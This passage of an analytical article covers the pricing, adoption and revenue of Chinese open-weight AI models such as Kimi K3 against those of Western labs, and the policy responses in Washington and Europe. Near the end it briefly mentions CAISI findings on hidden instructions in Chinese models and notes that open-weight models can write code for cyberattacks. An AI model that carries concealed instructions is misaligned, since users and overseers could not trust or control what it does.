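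### Whether cheap models threaten Western labs

Chinese models have been much cheaper at list price, as these examples from 2025 show:

| Model | Release | Dollars per million tokens of input | Dollars per million tokens of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Ernie 4.5 | March 2025 | 0.55 | 2.20 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.25 | 10.00 |
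| Moonshot K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

List prices exaggerate the difference, because a model that writes more tokens costs more per task. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that K2 Thinking used about twice as many tokens as GPT-5 for the same set of tests. Its output cost a quarter as much per token, but running the whole set still cost about 40% as much. CAISI found that GPT-5 mini, an American model, did similar work to DeepSeek's best model of September 2025 for 35% less on average.

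Free weights don't make a model free to use either. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) cites the analyst Weinbach as saying that K3 needs Nvidia equipment costing four to six million dollars per rack to run well. This is plausible because, even at half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than twice the memory of a server with eight H100 chips. Most companies will have to pay someone else to run it.

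Developers have nevertheless switched in large numbers. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many models, Chinese companies supplied all of the top five models and six of the top ten at one point in mid-July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Well-known companies use Chinese models too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company used Qwen for customer service, and the US start-up Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 on Kimi. Chinese open models also overtook American ones in downloads, with a share of 17.1% against 15.8% in the year to August 2025, according to a study by MIT and Hugging Face. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, called Chinese open models "unavoidable" that December.

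None of these figures measures revenue. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, while large companies often contract directly with OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider, so their usage doesn't appear there. Rankings by tokens also favour cheap models. If Chinese companies processed 60% of all tokens at a fifth of the American price, they would collect 23% of the revenue.

Judging by their revenue, the Western labs do not appear to be in trouble. Anthropic's annualised revenue, one month's income projected over a year, rose from about 9 billion dollars at the end of 2025 to more than 30 billion in April 2026, while Chinese models were spreading. Customers evidently pay extra for the best model if a mistake costs them more than the tokens do. But revenue is not profit, and OpenAI used up 2.5 billion dollars in cash in the first half of 2025 while taking in 4.3 billion. These figures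 also predate K3, and the labs need prices to stay high for years to recover what they are spending on data centres.

Chinese developers have earned far less. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and MiniMax had to publish their accounts before they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu had revenue of 191 million yuan, about 27 million dollars, in the first half of 2025 and lost twelve times as much. MiniMax took in 53 million dollars in the first nine months of that year and lost 186 million, not counting changes in the value of its shares. Fortune (2026) described open source, low costs and foreign markets as the Chinese companies' way to make money, but this is still mostly a plan. Alibaba is better placed than the start-ups, which have no cloud business, because it can give Qwen away and earn money from the cloud computing that Qwen's users need.

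Cheap models could hurt Western labs even if nobody in China makes a profit. They limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for ordinary tasks such as summarising a document, for which the second-best model is good enough. Yasir Atalan of CSIS told Fortune that US firms were looking for cheaper alternatives to bring down their prices. This threatens profit margins on older models, so the labs depend on keeping their lead of a few months. Gordon (2026) compared the reaction to K3 with Nvidia's fall of January 2025 in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*. But investors had been wrong about R1 in at least one respect, since American spending on chips grew afterwards.

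### Washington's response to K3

Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser developer Mozilla, told Axios that American AI executives would have little reason to lobby Washington against open-weight models unless they feared the competition. Krikorian has an interest too, since Mozilla campaigns for open software. A company lobbying for its profits can still be right about a danger. Weber had written in the NZZ (2025) eighteen months earlier that modern AI models can write code for cyberattacks. Nobody can monitor what people do with a copy of an open-weight model on their own machines.

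Fortune reported that by 27 July the US government was weighing limits on Chinese models, and that Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia had joined the debate with an open letter. These companies' interests differ from those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia sells the chips K3 runs on, and Microsoft rents computers to anyone who wants to use K3.

A ban would be easy to enforce against an app or an American cloud provider, but it would do little about weights people have already downloaded and nothing about users in other countries. It could also raise costs for American companies like Cursor while their foreign competitors kept using the cheap models. The case is stronger for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive systems, where CAISI's findings on hidden instructions matter more than price.

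Relying on American models had also become risky for Europeans. The US government briefly suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for users outside the United States. Shortly afterwards, the German AI expert Jürgen Seitz argued in the magazine *Focus+* that Europe should use Chinese open models until it has its own, as Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* reported. His argument is strongest for models that a European company runs itself, because neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch those off.

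Beijing could still stop the release of future models. A July reading list from the Hoover Institution includes a Financial Times report that the Chinese government was consulting companies on how to keep the West from acquiring the country's advanced technologies and best start-ups. If it decided that those technologies included models like K3, Europe would keep the copies it had, but they would be out of date within months.
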